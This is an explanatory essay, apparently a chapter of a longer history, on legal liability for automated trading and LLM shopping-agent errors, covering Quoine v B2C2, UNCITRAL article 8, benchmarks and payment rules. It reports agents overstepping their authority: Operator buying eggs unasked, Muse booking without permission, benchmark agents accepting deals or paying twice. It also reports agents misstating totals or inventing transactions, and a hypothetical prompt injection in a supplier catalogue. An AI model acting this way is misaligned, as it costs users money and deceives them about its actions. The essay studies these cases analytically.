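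Few states, if any, seem to have enacted the Model Law by late 2026. In May, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) predicted in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* that legislation would take time because legislators had more urgent business. Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The same article describes a possibly quicker route, a single model statute that draws on all of UNCITRAL's newer texts. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, adopted it in September 2025. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) includes a guide for countries that want to enact it.

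### Pulsar's ether under article 8

Article 8 was not in force in Singapore in April 2017, when Quoine's platform bought ether from B2C2 at 10 bitcoin each in Pulsar's name.

B2C2 could first argue that the parties had agreed otherwise. Every customer had accepted Quoine's terms, which made filled orders irreversible, and UNCITRAL's guide treats a platform's rules as a possible agreement among its users. But the same clause did not stop the Singapore courts from considering whether a mistake had undone the trades, so it would probably not have excluded article 8 either.

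It is less clear whether the purchase should be attributed to Quoine or to Pulsar. Quoine had written the software that closed Pulsar's position, and it controlled the settings, but Pulsar had agreed that the platform could do this, and the ether went to repay Pulsar's debt. A court would probably treat the purchase as Pulsar's.

Pulsar would then have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase. Its founder's surprise would not be enough, because this condition is objective. Quoine had warned customers that they might have to trade at "a very unfavorable price", but few people would take that to mean 250 times the market rate. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the start. Pulsar's case easily fits that description.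 If a court had attributed the purchase to Quoine instead, Quoine's case might not have fit, because Quoine had written the closing rule without a maximum price and could have worked out what a market order would do in an almost empty book.

The last condition is difficult because nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until the morning, so Pulsar would have to rely on what B2C2 should have known. The guide compares B2C2 with a reasonable person in the same situation, but does not specify whether that person is asleep or looking at the trades. If the person is asleep, a firm could avoid article 8 by leaving its program unattended, which would be a strange result for a law about automated systems. Someone awake with B2C2's prices from 15 exchanges would have known almost at once that no buyer expected to pay 10 bitcoin.

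The guide also describes this condition as concerning the party "seeking to rely" on the action, but it does not specify the time at which that party's knowledge should be judged. If that time is when B2C2 insisted on keeping the bitcoin, Boonen's email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" would count heavily against B2C2.

Pulsar would therefore probably win, a result closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority's decision. The majority's test required that the programmer had such mistakes in mind and was acting to take advantage of them. Under article 8, it is enough that B2C2 should have known that Pulsar did not expect the trades, and the mistake need not be about a term of the contract.

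Mance's approach is gentler in one respect, because a court could have attached conditions to a reversal or refused one that harmed innocent third parties. Article 8 would only prevent B2C2 from relying on the purchase, so other law would have to deal with the bitcoin its program had already resold. Under either approach, a court would have to decide how extreme a price must be for the rule to apply.

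### England waits

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, considered similar questions in its 2021 advice to the government on smart legal contracts, which are binding contracts in which a program defines or carries out some or all of the obligations. The Commission concluded that existing law could accommodate them without a new statute, and that judges could develop that law case by case where necessary. An English court hearing a dispute like Quoine's would therefore have to decide for itself whose knowledge counts.

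In July 2025 the Commission published a discussion paper on AI and the law, which made no proposals for reform. The Commission was concerned about "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person is legally responsible. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that the system itself could be liable. UNCITRAL's guide instead treats automated systems as tools whose output always belongs to a person. Legal personality would do little for a victim unless the system also had money or insurance.

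### Contract terms instead of statutes

Businesses don't have to wait for legislators. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model laws, is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms that companies can put into their own contracts or that a platform can impose on its users. The May 2026 draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, which the Institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". They lead to different results for Pulsar:

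| The outcome is unexpected if it | Pulsar's purchase at 10 bitcoin |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract | Doubtful, because Quoine's contract set no price range |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably unexpected |
| deviates from parameters or objectives set by the user | The definition doesn't fit, because Pulsar could not set any |

The first definition works well for companies that think about limits in advance. If Quoine's contract had capped forced closures at 10 percent above the usual price, nobody would have needed a trial to establish that a price of 10 bitcoin was outside the range. The second is the most useful to a party that failed to foresee the problem, but the parties would again have to argue about what was reasonable.

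The draft also lets the parties list the programs that each may use. Under one option, a party that runs any other program bears the consequences and may lose the right to complain of an unexpected outcome. If a contract had listed Knight Capital's new router code, the old code on the eighth server would have been unlisted. Such a term could prevent a firm from claiming that it did not expect the actions of software it had forgotten to replace.

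In May 2026 the UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) outlined a single text that would combine its six laws and conventions on electronic commerce, including the Model Law. The text is meant mainly as a compilation, so states would still have to decide whether they want a rule on unexpected actions by automated systems. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious change, a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. This would fill a practical gap in article 7 of the Model Law, since a court can hardly attribute a system's action to its user if nobody can identify the user.

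### Certainty or relief

The case for strict attribution is that a program's owner can test it and limit what it does, while a stranger on the other side of the trade can't see inside it. Letting owners out of these contracts could also tempt them to disown only their bad bargains, leaving sellers unsure whether a sale will stand. Suppose a faulty program buys a token for 120 dollars when the market price is 100. If the token is worth 150 the next morning, the owner keeps quiet and is 30 dollars ahead. If it has fallen to 80, he says he didn't expect the purchase and avoids a loss of 40.

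Article 8 limits this tactic because the seller must at least have had reason to know of the surprise. He probably had no such reason at 120 dollars, so the sale stands, but at 10,000 dollars he can hardly claim to have relied on an ordinary bargain. Sellers would be uncertain mainly about extreme prices, though that is also where the most money is at stake.

The case for relief is that a surprise can cause a loss far out of proportion to the carelessness behind it, and that strict attribution gives the difference to someone who did nothing to earn it. Strict attribution may also reward people for looking for others' errors, as happened with MakerDAO's zero bids. Under a rule like article 8, a borrower could have argued that anyone who bought ten ether for almost nothing must have known that she did not expect it. The keeper might have answered that the auction code was public and had no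 minimum price. But the guide accepts that a party may not readily understand technical information about a system, so her access to the code would not necessarily defeat her claim.

Owners would still have reason to be careful under article 8, because they would bear every loss that the other side had no reason to suspect. That would include the losses on most of Knight Capital's trades, since the prices were close to the market's.

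The disagreement is sharper over programs that behave unpredictably. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that AI agents will exceed their instructions, so a company that deploys one can't use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse. They are writing about liability for harm, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to article 8. That would probably go too far, because no owner of such an agent could then claim to have been reasonably surprised, and the exception would not cover the systems that UNCITRAL mainly had in mind. Under the guide, the test is whether the particular action could have been expected. A person may know that her shopping agent sometimes picks the wrong kettle but have no reason to expect it to pay 40,000 dollars for one.

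The American rule on typing errors avoids much of this argument by putting the risk on the party that could most easily have prevented the error, the seller who left out a confirmation screen. On 19 April 2017, Quoine could most easily have prevented the error, but it was neither the buyer nor the seller. Strict attribution would have left Pulsar owing thousands of bitcoin, and article 8 would have left B2C2 with the cost of undoing its resales. Either of them would then have needed a separate claim against Quoine, and the Model Law leaves claims against the system's operator to other law.

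## 2025 and 2026: shopping agents built on language models, and who pays for their errors

In the trading cases from 2010 onwards, engineers could eventually identify the rule, setting or missing limit that had caused the loss. Since early 2025, consumers have been able to delegate their shopping to programs built on language models, whose errors can't be traced to the code in this way. When one of these programs buys the wrong thing, the American rules on who pays come mostly from older laws on bank cards and transfers.

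### A request instead of a rule

The camera dealer had to write out her rule in three lines, but the user of a shopping agent built on a language model can type "find a present for a ten-year-old who likes chess, under 40 dollars", and the model chooses the steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and plans again.

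OpenAI's Operator, an early version for consumers, went through this loop in a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it took in web pages as screenshots and used the same mouse and keyboard actions as a person. Shops therefore didn't have to build anything for it, but it had to read prices from pages designed for people and sometimes misread them.

The same request can also lead to a different purchase the next time. Models usually have some randomness in how they choose their words, and Reid and colleagues note that a small change in the wording of a request can change the result. They distinguish an agent's capability, whether it can do a task, from its reliability, whether it does the task every time. Suppose an agent is supposed to ask before each purchase but fails to do so once in 100 times on average. The chance of at least one unapproved purchase in 100 is

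1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The artists behind the Random Darknet Shopper accepted odds like these because they wanted surprises. Someone ordering groceries usually doesn't.

### Many users, few buyers

Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. About a month later, 1.8 million people were using it every day, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. OpenAI released Dots in late September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay 20 dollars a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers across all its plans, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). However, its payment system, ChatGPT Wallet, is available only in the United States.

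Retailers have their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can buy a product automatically once its price falls to a level the user has set, while Google's Universal Cart watches prices but leaves the buying to the user, according to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026). The Amazon feature is in effect a limit order. The user has already chosen the product and the highest price, which leaves little for a model to get wrong.

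Most people still use these tools for advice. Infostart cites a survey by the National Retail Federation, an American trade group, in which about 59 percent of respondents planned to use AI for their Black Friday shopping. Only 6 percent of those who used AI made purchases with it, and 45 percent said that nothing would persuade them to do so.

Some sellers, including Delta and United Airlines, ban agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon has blocked Muse, objecting that the agent doesn't identify itself as a bot. Amazon also has a commercial reason, since it earned more than $68 billion last year from advertisements, which depend on people browsing its site.

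### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The best-documented unwanted purchase, also one of the smallest, began in February 2025, when the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He wrote in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he had logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which held his credit card details.

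Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase.

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| A dozen eggs | 13.19 |
| Delivery | 7.99 |
| Service fees | 4.00 |
| Tip | 3.00 |
| Priority fee | 3.00 |
| Bag | 0.25 |
| Total | 31.43 |

Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68. It had made a similar mistake while looking for a cheaper internet plan for Fowler, when it missed a minus sign and mistook a $13 saving for a price of $13 a month.

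Operator's choice of eggs is easier to defend than its decision to buy them. With a $20 minimum, Fowler could not have bought the cheaper eggs for just $5.99, so Instacart may have been a reasonable place to look. But he had asked Operator only to find eggs, and OpenAI's safeguards required his confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

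This incident doesn't fit any of the four situations described at the start of this history. Fowler asked for what he wanted, he had not let the program decide whether to buy, and nobody has suggested that an old version was running. Operator did not follow the instructions from either its user or its maker, whereas Knight Capital's router and Quoine's platform had followed their code.

### A speaking slot in Davos and a room on Airbnb

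A startup founder, Sebastian Heyneman, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, said such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. This resembles the camera dealer's mistake, because Heyneman apparently didn't tell the agent his budget. A human assistant would probably have mentioned the fee before agreeing to it.

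Meta's AI agent Muse had drawn several complaints by November 2026, when it had more than 10 million downloads. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, in The Straits Times, carries a Reuters report based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said it had told users about transactions that never happened, or had invented prices for products they then bought, which cost them money. Meta called the examples Reuters presented "isolated incidents".

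That may be true, but nobody outside the companies can tell. The posts came from employees who had a feedback group for reporting faults, but an ordinary customer who loses 12 dollars on eggs may not tell anyone. Experiments give a better idea of how often agents go wrong, although they use invented owners and sellers.

### Do agents stay within their authority?

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which a model negotiates for a simulated owner. The owner sets two thresholds. For example, someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept 300 dollars or more by itself, want to be asked about offers between 250 and 300, and refuse anything lower. An agent that accepts 270 dollars without asking exceeds its authority, even though the owner might well have agreed. Asking uses only one of the agent's ten turns.

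Liu ran 17 openly available models through 1,435 scenarios each. Depending on the model, 2 to 23 percent of negotiations ended with the agent accepting an offer or sharing a protected document without the required approval. Offers below the owner's absolute minimum were a smaller problem for most models, but many revealed that minimum to the other side. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a 140-dollar credit. The model replied that its client would take 165 but would file a complaint if the offer stayed below 145, and it got exactly 145.

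Agents also sometimes failed to follow instructions that changed partway through. In 30 percent of the situations the owner raised the minimum during the negotiation, and 13 percent of the agreements reached after that met only the old minimum. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case: a company cuts a procurement agent's spending limit from 20,000 to 10,000 dollars, and an unsanctioned purchase follows. An agent still using the old limit would treat an order for 15,000 dollars as permitted. Knight Capital's eighth server had also acted on instructions its owner had replaced, but a technician could fix that by installing the new code.

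The best model Liu tested negotiated a correct result without a serious breach in 75 percent of the scenarios. A simple rule-based program did so in 92 percent, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. Liu left out the leading commercial models and switched off extended reasoning in several of the models tested, so paid products probably do better.

### Paying twice for the same thing

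Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested leading commercial models. They gave 12 models a small budget of real digital dollars and 80 tasks that required buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. A dishonest seller might ask for more than its list price or demand a second payment for data the agent had already bought.

Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Astra powered OpenAI's Dots at launch. Other models did much worse. When sellers asked for a second payment, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while its Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

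Some of Sonnet's errors cost little. In one task, it paid a seller another tenth of a cent for a document it had already bought. Opus refused the same charge and bought the document from another seller for one cent. Chen and colleagues failed Sonnet and passed Opus, although Sonnet had spent less in total. Their rule against paying twice is still sensible, because an agent that makes this mistake with a document may also make it with a laptop.

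A perfect record over 80 tasks doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because its true error rate could still be almost 4 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and their company operates the service through which the models ran.

Shopping agents also seem to be better at paying correctly than at choosing the right product. Visa tested 22 models on shopping tasks, and they failed almost 43 percent of the time, according to Infostart. In 54 percent of the failures, the model recommended a product that didn't meet the shopper's needs. Even the best models failed nearly a fifth of the tests.

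### When should an agent ask?

An agent may find the right shoes for its owner and still not be entitled to buy them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied this difference with 270 invented shopping and hotel cases. They started with a favourable case, such as a well-fitting shoe at a normal price with free returns, and usually changed one fact at a time, for example by making the sale final or removing any mention of fit from the reviews.

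Fifteen people imagined themselves as the shopper and chose whether the agent should not buy, ask first or buy automatically. "Ask first" was the most common answer. The researchers then gave similar cases to 16 models, which often bought where people wanted them to stop. Some bought even when their own output recorded that necessary information was missing. When the only drawback was a seller without ratings, one model never bought, while the models that bought most often did so at least 93 percent of the time.

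The instructions partly explain this. The researchers told the models that the user wanted messages only when necessary, and that recommending a product was not enough to complete the task. These instructions are realistic, but they push a model towards buying.

People also disagreed with one another, so no single rule would have suited all of them. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of model and instructions the researchers tried. Its training on clothes did not carry over to hotels, so a new user would have to answer dozens of questions for each kind of purchase before the program could predict when the agent should ask.

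### An agent with 100 dollars spends 150

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most 100 dollars, and it buys one for 150. The shop doesn't know about her limit. A human agent might owe her the extra 50 dollars, as in the errand that Riedl and Desai imagined, but a program has no money of its own. She can try to get the money back from her bank, the shop or the company that provided the agent.

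Her chances with the bank depend on how the agent paid. Mondaq published a legal briefing that sets out the American rules:

| Payment | Rule | Likely result for the 150 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E presumes that she authorised the payment if she gave the agent her credentials | She pays, even though the agent ignored her limit |
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority | She probably pays, but can dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed |
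| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to the payment | A business in her position pays, even for an unauthorised order |

Under Regulation E, her limit matters very little, because she handed over the means of payment and the bank could not have known what she had told the agent. She can protect herself against later purchases by telling the bank she has withdrawn the agent's permission, but that won't undo the first one.

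The credit card rule is less certain because it relies on apparent authority, which developed for human agents. The woman arguably led the shop to trust her agent by giving it a working card, and the shop had no reason to suspect a limit of 100 dollars. A court that treats the agent as a tool would reach the same result more directly, because the purchase would be her own act.

Riedl and Desai are more hopeful about credit cards. They expect that if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority, card companies will reverse many such payments through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. A bank may well do this for a good customer. But the briefing on Mondaq suggests that the customer has a right to a chargeback only if something was wrong with the goods or their delivery, and the grinder may not be faulty.

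The shop would also have a fair complaint, because it delivered what somebody ordered at the advertised price, then lost the sale over an instruction it never saw. Some customers will simply regret a purchase and blame the agent, and a shop with too many chargebacks may have to pay penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

The woman's remaining option is a claim against the company that provided the agent. No payment statute covers this dispute, so she would have to rely on general contract and agency law, and the outcome would depend on what she had said and what records survived. A clear limit of 100 dollars gives her a strong case on the facts, but the provider's terms may still defeat it. Meta's terms, for example, make users responsible for what Muse does.

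### Target, American Express and the British regulator

Retailers have been writing similar terms. On 22 March 2026 Target changed its terms for an assistant based on Google's Gemini model. Thubron quotes the terms in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. If a customer lets the assistant act for her, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Target also declines to guarantee that the assistant will act as the customer intends.

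The clause is less harsh than it sounds, because Target still accepts returns under its normal policy. The woman could return the grinder for 150 dollars, which is better than arguing over 50. She couldn't do the same with a non-refundable hotel room or food she had already eaten.

Card networks have concentrated on the providers. Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instructions, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Visa can fine a provider that ignores these rules. But the rules don't decide disputes between a provider and its user, and following them doesn't protect the provider from the user's claim.

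American Express went further in April 2026 and promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, provided they use an agent it has approved. In November, Kiplinger described it as the only card provider to offer such protection. The woman with the grinder is an obvious candidate for it. Heyneman's case would be harder, since his agent did find him a speaking slot and the error was arguably his for not mentioning a budget.

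In Britain, fully autonomous shopping agents are not yet readily available, largely because payment rules require the customer's active consent at the point of sale. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, issued guidance on such agents in March 2026. A retailer is responsible if its agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent, and the fine can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. This helps a customer when a retailer's agent misstates a price or her rights, but it doesn't obviously help her if her own agent ignores her budget. It is also unclear whether Britain's usual protections for card payments would cover purchases made through an AI platform.

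Banks are unhappy with the uncertainty too. In September 2026 six of them, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published a paper called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Centrum.cz's *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?* reported that they want it to be clear when an AI is making a purchase and to be able to trace what the customer agreed to. That would make disputes easier to settle, though the record could also show that the customer authorised more than she remembered.

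### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the rule?

If a seller mistakenly lists a 1,500-dollar laptop for 15 dollars and a shopping agent buys it, a court applying the Quoine test would look at what the programmer knew and intended. But nobody wrote a rule for this purchase, and Thorley left such programs for later cases, so a court would have to look at what someone else knew and intended.

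The developer that trained the model is the closest equivalent to a programmer. Its engineers surely know that agents will come across typing errors, and the Singapore majority did not require a programmer to foresee the particular mistake. But knowing that mispriced laptops exist is different from planning to profit from them. If the engineers' intentions decided the case, the buyer would almost always keep the laptop, whatever her own intentions were.

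Another company may have deployed the model, as Target did with Gemini. Riedl and Desai explain that the deploying company can add standing instructions that the user doesn't see and that the model is generally supposed to put ahead of hers. A company that told its agent to buy at once whenever a price looked like a mistake would be in much the same position as a programmer who had set a trap. If this were held against a user who knew nothing about it, she would lose only a windfall and get her 15 dollars back, which makes the result less unfair than it may seem.

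The user has the best claim to be the person whose knowledge matters. She started the agent and gets the laptop, and the Singapore majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes the purchase to her as well, though it leaves open whose knowledge counts. If she asked for "obvious pricing errors", a court would need no further evidence of what she knew. If she asked for the cheapest laptop with a large screen, she did not know about the error, and she could keep a bargain that she would have had to give up if she had seen the listing herself.

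The agent's records may complicate her defence. Models often write working notes, which might include the sentence "this is probably a pricing error". The program cannot know anything in the legal sense, but the user may have been able to read the note. Users may well skip such notes, just as Knight Capital's staff overlooked their router's warning emails. An unread note would hardly prove the actual knowledge that the common-law defence requires, but it might help a seller who relied on equity instead.

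Mance's test from the Quoine dissent is easier to apply to such agents, because it doesn't require a court to decide whose knowledge counts. A reasonable person who saw a $1,500 laptop on sale for $15 would recognise the mistake, whether the buyer was a person, a simple rule or a language model.

More often, the agent's owner will want to escape the deal. The older cases give her little help. Instacart could not have known from Fowler's order that he did not want eggs, so neither the defence of mistake nor a rule like UNCITRAL's optional article 8 would have released him. The owner's position is much stronger if the seller misled the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose procurement agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's catalogue contains hidden text telling such agents to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable.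 The agent obeys and orders from that supplier forty times, at 20 percent above the market price, before the monthly review. If the supplier planted the text, it knew why the agent was overpaying and could hardly claim to be an innocent party.

### Limits, confirmations and mandates

Three common precautions are a spending limit, a confirmation before each payment, and a recorded mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may buy. They work well against some errors but not at all against others. In the last example below, which comes from Riedl and Desai and is also hypothetical, a user wants an item for less than 500 dollars. Her agent finds it for 425 and 450 dollars but chooses the 450-dollar offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller.

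| Purchase | Spending limit | Confirmation | Recorded mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs that nobody ordered | Stops it only if the limit is below $31.43 | Stops it if the agent really asks | Stops it, since the user approved no purchase |
| A grinder for 150 dollars instead of 100 | Stops it | Stops it if she checks the price | Stops it |
| Forty overpriced orders | A limit per order misses it | Probably misses it, since each order looks normal | Stops some orders if it sets a total budget |
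| An item for 450 dollars instead of 425 | Misses it | Misses it unless she compares prices | Misses it |

A spending limit works best outside the model. Kiplinger's article recommends a separate bank account with a small balance, so that an agent can't spend more than that however badly it misreads a request. Liu tried something similar with one model, adding ordinary code that checked each binding step. The code prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the model still revealed its owner's minimum price because the code did not check its messages.

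At 20 percent above the market price, an order for 50,000 rupees includes about 8,333 rupees of overpayment. Forty such orders would waste roughly 333,000 rupees, even though each one stayed within the limit. A total budget of 200,000 rupees a month would have stopped the agent after four orders, but it could also have stopped the factory from buying things it needed.

Confirmation gives users a chance to catch errors that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI requires users to approve every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, and the approval leaves a record. The wallet also hides the card number from the agent and the shop. But the wallet's check can't protect a card that a shop has already saved, and Operator used a saved card to buy the eggs.

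The user also has to see the right figures. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs at $19.68, the total it later reported, he might have agreed and still paid $31.43. The confirmation screen should take its price directly from the shop's checkout, not from the model's summary. Even then, people stop reading when they see too many requests. Citigroup's trader dismissed a long list of warnings at once, and the six-year-old in Dallas most likely confirmed the dollhouse order.

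Providers have a commercial reason to make their agents ask fewer questions, since an agent that checks every detail saves its user little time. In December 2026 OpenAI advertised that Dots were "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". This is an improvement when the agent has interpreted the earlier permission correctly, but an agent that has misinterpreted it could buy the wrong thing without asking.

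Recorded mandates, such as those in AP2, a payment protocol that Google launched in 2025, are meant to state a user's permission precisely enough for other companies to check. In version 0.2, as *ActWithin* (2026) describes it, a user who is present approves the final purchase. If she will be away, she instead approves an open mandate, which sets conditions and is tied to her agent's digital key. The agent later presents this mandate with signed details of the purchase. The merchant checks that it may complete the sale, and the companies handling the payment check that they may pay.

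For the coffee grinder, the mandate would set a maximum of 100 dollars, so a payment of 150 dollars would fail the check regardless of the model's output. AP2 also supports total budgets and limits on how often an agent may buy. It is less suited to a shopping list that needs two shops, because the current version's rule on permitted items doesn't by itself divide one open mandate among several checkouts.

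A mandate can enforce only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The briefing on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all of its user's specifications but gives her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. The signed mandate would probably weaken her complaint, because it would show that she had approved the conditions the ticket met and had set no minimum connection time.
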